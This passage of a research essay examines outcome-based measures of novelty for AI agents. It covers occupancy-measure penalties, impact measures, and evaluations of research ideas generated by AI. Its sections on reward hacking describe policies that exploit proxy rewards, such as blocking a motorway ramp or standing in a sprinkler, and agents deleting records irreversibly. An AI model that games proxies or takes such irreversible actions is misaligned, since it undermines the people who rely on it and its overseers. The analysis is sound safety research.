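The measure is better evidence that a strategy is rare than that it is common. A strategy that always lands in a cell can't be more probable than the cell, so a nearly empty cell is good evidence that the strategy is rare. But a full cell may also contain rare strategies that reach a familiar result by a route the descriptor ignores.

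Three choices can make an ordinary solution look rare:

- *Cells that are too small.* A 100 × 100 grid has as many cells as there are samples in the example, so even a typical solution may land in an empty one. Scoring a fresh batch of base-model solutions would show how often this happens.
- *Counting failures.* Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, and half of its successes land in the found solution's cell. The cell then has 0.5% of all samples but 50% of the successful ones. If we want to know whether the method is unusual, the second figure is more informative.
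- *Sampling from the wrong source.* ShinkaEvolve uses several language models. Samples from only one of them could make another model's usual behaviour look new.

Two of the experiments above already contain much of what this comparison needs. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used a grid of five genres by five tones to compare 200 poems that GPT-4 wrote independently with 200 steps of QDAIF using the same model. The best quality ratings in each cell added up to 76 for the independent poems and 130 for QDAIF. Since ratings were at most 10, QDAIF must have filled at least 13 of the 25 cells on average. These totals don't show how many independent poems landed in each cell. Counting those poems by cell would show how rare each combination of genre and tone is, but not how rare an outcome is.

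Sakarvadia and colleagues come closer to measuring outcomes. They compared step-by-step searches with repeated, independent attempts by the same model from the same starting solution. The independent attempts were generally more varied, and the searches became less varied as they went on. This comparison measures variety within each set, so it doesn't show whether the searches reached solutions that independent attempts would rarely produce. The researchers had already run every solution to score it, so recording a few more numbers from each run would make it possible to count how many independent attempts behave like the search's best result.

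### Plans that are costly or dangerous to run

The grid requires running the base model's solutions as well as the found one. This takes little compute for circle packing. But if each archive plan takes a minute on a test server, 10,000 runs take about a week on one machine, and the 3 million runs needed to get an upper limit below one in a million would take almost six years.

*BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) adapts novelty search to cases where each run is an expensive simulation or laboratory experiment. The method fits a statistical model to the runs so far, predicts the outcomes of untried candidates, and next runs a candidate whose predicted outcome is far from those already seen. It typically starts with 20 random runs and adds between 80 and 300 more.

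One test of BEACON shows how unevenly random samples can fill a grid. The test used an artificial problem with two outcomes and divided the outcome space into 10 × 10 cells. Most of the results from 10,000 random inputs fell near the centre, and many cells had few or none. BEACON reached nearly 80% of the cells with its small budget, while competing methods stayed below about 40%.

That efficiency doesn't directly help us measure base-model mass. BEACON chooses unusual candidates, so we can't use the share of its runs that land in a cell to estimate how often the base model would land there. We would have to apply the statistical model to random base-model samples and count the predicted outcomes. In a rare cell, even a small error rate could produce more false hits than true ones, as it could with a judge.

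Outcomes are also harder to predict from text than from the inputs in these tests, which were mostly lists of physical or chemical properties. Such a statistical model assumes that similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes, so one that compared the wording of the two archive plans would probably predict the same result for both. A language model could read each plan and predict its effects, but then the descriptor would depend on a judge again.

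Even when outcomes are predicted, some dangerous plans still have to be run, and they need a safe place to run. Tang and colleagues describe a version of BEACON that avoids outcomes the user has ruled out, but it relies on predictions, so a run can still end in a ruled-out outcome. The archive plans can be run safely on a test server with disposable records. A plan to negotiate a contract or persuade a particular person has no equivalent test environment, because the first attempt changes the situation for the next, and thousands of base-model plans would need the same starting point.

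## Measuring novelty by what happens when a plan is carried out

Behaviour descriptors are hand-picked summaries of outcomes, so they miss any difference that nobody thought to record. Reinforcement learning offers a fuller description, the *occupancy measure*, which covers every situation a policy gets into and what it does there. In simulations, keeping this measure close to that of a trusted policy has prevented some bad behaviour. But distance alone can't show whether an unusual outcome is better or worse than the usual one.

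### Occupancy measures

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the occupancy measure of a policy as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ],

where s is a state of the environment, a is an action, and the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The result is the share of its time, weighted towards early steps, that the policy spends in each state taking each action.

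A policy's average reward is the sum, over all states s and actions a, of μ(s, a) times the reward for taking a in s. Two policies with the same occupancy measure μ therefore have the same average reward whenever the reward depends only on the state and action.

The differences this measure detects depend on what the state includes. One of the two archive plans is dangerous because it deletes the originals before checking the copy. If the state includes whether the check is done, only that plan has any weight on deleting the originals while the copy is unchecked. If the state records only which servers hold files, the plans differ mainly in how long the originals remain.

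Penalties used in training usually compare action probabilities instead. In each state the new policy reaches, they compare its probabilities for the next action with those of the *base policy*, which plays the role of the base model. These penalties don't directly measure where the actions lead. In a blood-glucose simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its action probabilities are close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

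### A small change repeated 100 times

Suppose an agent works for 100 steps, and at each step it could do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of some records. The base policy does this with probability 0.0001 per step and the new policy with probability 0.01. The KL divergence at each step is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999) = 0.036 nats,

which looks negligible. But the chance of losing the records at some point rises from 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 1%, to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If we give all 100 steps equal weight, the share of time that the agent spends with the records gone rises from 0.5% to 37%.

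The total divergence does reflect the change. The new policy faces the choice about 63 times on average, because the choice no longer arises once the records are gone. Each time adds 0.036 nats, which gives a total of about 2.3 nats. By the data-processing inequality, the total can't be smaller than the divergence between the two policies' distributions over the outcomes "lost" and "kept", which is 2.27 nats here. Almost all of the total therefore comes from whether the records are lost, and the small remainder comes from when they are lost.

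The total still doesn't show what changed. A policy that always gives its log file a name the base policy would choose one time in ten has a divergence of ln 10, which is also 2.3 nats. The two totals alone don't distinguish the lost records from the renamed log.

*SAT* (2026), a paper on training teams of language models, sets a general limit on how far small changes can build up. The difference between the states that two policies visit is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest difference between their action probabilities in any state. When γ is 0.99, this factor is 198, so if the policies differ by 1% at each step, the limit allows almost any difference in the states they visit.

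Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty based on the average divergence between action probabilities, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward than the base policy. In their example, the base policy has a small chance at each step of leaving a good state for a bad one, and the new policy doubles that chance. If the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the average divergence is below 0.0004 nats per step, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two thirds. The proof relies on averaging over steps. The total KL divergence in this example doesn't vanish as the steps become smaller and more numerous, which is another reason to prefer totals to averages.

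### Keeping outcomes close in simulations

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, which they define as optimising a stand-in for the true reward, called a proxy, and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. They studied it in five environments:

- *Traffic.* The policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers near a motorway on-ramp. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. A policy trained on the proxy alone stops a car on the ramp, so the motorway flows freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.
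- *Pandemic.* The policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost.
- *Glucose.* The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- *Gridworld.* A robot on a small grid waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.
- *Language-model feedback.* A language model answers prompts, with a small reward model as the proxy for a larger one.

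Their main theorem says that the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where r is the correlation between the two rewards in the base policy's usual behaviour. Both gains are in standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy. The term χ² (*chi-squared divergence*) is the average of μ_new/μ_base − 1 over what the new policy does. With a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 4 and a proxy gain of 1.5, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4. If χ² is 9, the bound falls to about −0.4 and no longer rules out a loss.

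Chi-squared divergence gives far more weight than KL divergence to situations the base policy rarely reaches. If the new policy spends 1% of its time in a state where the base policy spends a millionth of its time, this adds about 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but about 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

A traffic simulation has too many states to list with their probabilities, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio μ_new/μ_base with a *discriminator*, a neural network that learns to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. If it trains on equal numbers of examples from each policy, and 90% of the examples of some situation come from the new policy, the best estimate it can output for that situation is 90%. This corresponds to a ratio of 90% to 10%, or 9. Training repeats four steps: run both policies, update the discriminator, lower the reward wherever the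 estimated ratio is high, and update the new policy.

In the glucose simulation, the discriminator's estimates matched the correct values well. The estimates are less trustworthy for situations that never occur in the base policy's runs, because the discriminator has no data to distinguish a true ratio of a hundred from one of a million.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs with χ² penalties. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

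| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Proxy, penalty on state–action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
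| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on state–action occupancy did better than the penalty on action probabilities in all four environments. In the glucose simulation, it closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while the other penalty gave no improvement. In the pandemic simulation it closed only 11% of the gap, and in the traffic environment it did only slightly better than the penalty on action probabilities.

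The penalty on states alone did clearly worse than the action penalty in traffic, so measuring outcomes isn't always better than measuring actions. Whether it is better depends on what the description of the outcome includes.

For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty weight that gave the most true reward. A developer who could see only the proxy wouldn't know which weight that was. This matters less for the occupancy penalties, which worked well over a wider range of weights. The experiment is good evidence that occupancy distance makes a useful training penalty, but it doesn't test whether the distance ranks individual solutions by novelty, because nobody labelled solutions as novel or ordinary.

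### Why a single answer gains nothing

The table leaves out language-model feedback because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. Each token is an action and the text so far is the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the probability of reaching that text is the product of the token probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that the KL divergence between two models' occupancy measures equals the total discounted divergence over the tokens. Their language-model experiment could therefore compare only χ² with KL divergence. The true reward was 16.94 with a χ² penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty.

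They expected the two measures to differ once developers trained agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Such an agent changes things outside its own text, and many different transcripts can leave a server in the same condition. But the measures differ only if we define the state as what is on the server. If the state is the agent's whole transcript, the total KL divergence again depends only on the agent's choices, because the server's replies have the same probability under either policy given the same transcript so far, so they cancel out of the ratio. An occupancy measure over transcripts therefore still compares wording and actions.

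*Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-compute way to compare agents' actions without running the agents. It takes a shared set of existing runs, computes how likely each agent would have been to take the recorded actions, and uses these log-likelihoods as the agent's coordinates on a map. Across eight models, ranking pairs of agents by their distance on the map gave much the same order as ranking them by the KL divergence measured directly between their runs. Like any total divergence, though, this measure can be large when two agents only take different routes to the same result.

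### When the better solution is further away

Penalising distance assumes that the bad solutions are further from the base policy than the good ones. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. In each, they compared three policies: a safe one that had learned in a version of the gridworld without the flaw, one that exploited the flaw, and an intended one trained on the true reward. They then looked for a penalty weight λ > 0 that would make

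observed reward − λ × distance from the safe policy

highest for the intended policy.

Suppose the safe policy earns 10, the intended one 15 and the exploiting one 30, and the intended and exploiting policies are 2 and 3 units from the safe one. The intended policy scores above the safe one only if 15 − 2λ > 10, so λ must be below 2.5. It scores above the exploiting policy only if 15 − 2λ > 30 − 3λ, so λ must be above 15. No value of λ satisfies both conditions. If the exploiting policy were 10 units from the safe one, any λ between about 1.9 and 2.5 would work.

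The table shows how often a suitable weight existed across ten training runs. "Graded" policies choose an action more often the higher its value. "Near-greedy" policies choose the highest-valued action, except for a 5% chance of a random one.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
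| Graded, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, where a switch makes harmful rocks appear to give ten times as much reward as diamonds, no weight worked. The other results depend heavily on how the policies choose their actions, so the percentages reflect that choice as much as they reflect the gridworlds. Even a figure of 60% overstates what a developer could achieve, because each run could use a different weight, while a developer would have to settle on one.

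Opryshko and colleagues only ranked policies they had already trained. Training with the penalty could find a compromise that beats the safe policy without matching the intended one, and their test would not reveal this. The test does show that the penalty often can't favour the best solution.

Tomato watering appears in both papers, with apparently opposite results. The reference policies probably explain much of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their base policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time, so the good solution was close to the base policy and reaching it mostly meant removing the random actions. Opryshko and colleagues' safe policy came from a modified gridworld and carried over imperfectly to the full one, so the intended policy was further from it.

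The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues also applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy can reach. They point out that their penalised objective can't lead to an improvement that requires doing something entirely new. Those are the most interesting cases for detecting novelty. Distance from the usual outcomes can show that a solution deserves a closer look, but someone still has to judge whether the new outcome is better or worse.

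Opryshko and colleagues' own method relies on such a judgement. Before learning from a surprising experience, the agent forecasts how its behaviour would change, and it discards the experience if the new behaviour scores lower under its current estimates. This prevented reward hacking in all four gridworlds without a penalty on distance. However, the method needs initial data with no examples of the flaw being exploited, and it can't reject an exploit that already scores well under the agent's estimates.

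### Impact measures

Researchers working on *impact measures* had earlier tried to decide which outcome differences should count. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would be if it had done nothing. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable if the agent does nothing. In the simplest version, an action that cuts off three of them gets a penalty of 3/10. Deleting the originals when the copy is corrupt would be penalised, because no later action can bring the records back. Renaming a file would bring little or no penalty, because the agent can rename it again.

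Alexander Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises actions that raise or lower its ability to achieve them. Gaining administrator access could therefore incur a penalty even if the agent destroys nothing.

Both methods compare an action with inaction, not with what a base model would do, so they can assign a large impact to a plan that the base model proposes every time and none to a very rare one. A novelty measure could still use the same idea by recording which options a plan destroys or creates and comparing the found solution's record with those of base-model runs. This would ignore harmless differences such as the name of a log file, but someone would still have to choose which states or goals to include.

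### Research ideas before and after execution

Gridworld plans are much simpler than the plans people ask language models for. The best evidence on real plans comes from a pair of studies in which experts rated written research ideas and other experts then spent months carrying some of them out.

In the first study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote an idea on one of seven topics about prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model put all the ideas into the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing who wrote them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

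The reviews were noisy. The researchers split the reviewers in half and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas scored in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human ideas also may not have been the experts' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs for the study.

The novelty ratings compare the ideas with published research, so they don't measure how unusual an idea is for the model. The agent wrote 4,000 candidate ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct by an embedding-similarity threshold. An idea can be new to reviewers even if the model proposes it repeatedly.

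In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI agent. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper on the results. They could change experimental details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

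| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The AI ideas then scored lower on average, but with only 43 projects, this difference could be due to chance.

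The effectiveness scores are the most relevant to predicting outcomes from a written plan. Reviewers expected the AI ideas to work considerably better than the human ones, but the AI ideas did not. Many reviewers had assumed from the written plan that a method would succeed, but after seeing results they noticed weak baselines, heavy computing requirements and small gains.

The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is harder to interpret. Both review forms asked about the idea's novelty, and the methods stayed the same, so the ideas were no less new than before. The second group of reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily from a full paper, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion of everything else. Si and colleagues don't separate these explanations. In either case, experts' novelty ratings depend partly on how much of the work they are shown.

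Novelty scores before execution were also nearly uncorrelated with novelty scores afterwards (−0.02 for AI ideas and −0.08 for human ideas). With so few projects, though, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.4, and disagreement between reviewers would make any real relationship look weaker.

### What validation would need

Three keyword searches of preprints found no outcome-space novelty measure validated for language-model agents by late 2026. The searches were narrow, so one may exist in a journal, a company report or a paper that uses other terms.

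*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the nearest match. It studied agents on ten machine-learning competitions, and three annotators rated how far each of 300 attempts departed from the agent's earlier attempts in the same run. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.73 for a GPT-5 judge, 0.64 for the embedding distance to the closest earlier attempt, and 0.50 for the average distance to all earlier attempts. This properly validates the automatic measures against human labels, but the measures used the agents' plans and code, not what the code did when it ran. They also compared each attempt with the agent's own earlier attempts, not with a fresh sample from the base model.

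An outcome-space version would first need a description of the outcome, agreed before anyone looks at the found solutions. Otherwise, someone could easily choose features that make a particular solution look strange. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes coding agents by features such as the share of steps that run tests and how often errors occur. These features describe how an agent works, not the condition in which it leaves a project. For the archive plans, a suitable description might list, for both a good copy and a corrupt one, which records survive, who can read them and which changes someone could still undo.

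The next requirement is a *sampled base-model reference*: many runs of the base model on the same task with the same prompt and tools. Existing large collections of agent runs aren't designed for this. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gathers 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks, then analyses at most 30 for each combination of model, type of task and surrounding software. That breadth is useful for comparing models, but it can't show how often one model reaches a given outcome on one task. In the 100-step example, where the base policy loses the records 1% of the time, you would need about 300 base runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss.

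Validation also needs independent labels from people who see what happened but not the plan's wording or the measure's score. The question they answer matters. Bhushan and colleagues asked whether an attempt took a meaningfully different approach from earlier ones, and gave examples for each rating. Agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Si and colleagues instead asked reviewers to compare each idea with existing work on its topic, which is probably harder than comparing it with a visible set of alternatives. A validation study could show annotators 20 ordinary outcomes from the base model and ask whether the found solution's outcome belongs among them.

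Finally, the measure must *predict something useful on new tasks*. Performance is a poor target, because Bhushan and colleagues found no reliable link between novelty and performance within runs. Their agents' solutions also differed more from earlier human work than human medal winners' solutions did, yet performed worse. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) examines a more promising target, whether varied behaviour helps agents cope when the environment changes. But it measures variety across a set of runs, so its test would have to be adapted to single solutions.

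A safety check would naturally look for serious faults that the search's score ignores. Suppose 50 of 1,000 found solutions have such a fault. Experts who review 100 solutions at random will find about five. If they review the 100 with the most unusual outcomes and find 20, the measure is worth using, unless ranking by likelihood, embedding distance or an LLM judge does as well for less money. The test should use tasks that played no part in choosing the outcome description, and reviewers should check a random sample of the remaining 900 solutions to estimate how many faults the measure missed. They should also count the unusual solutions that turned out to be improvements, since a developer who blocked everything unusual would lose them.
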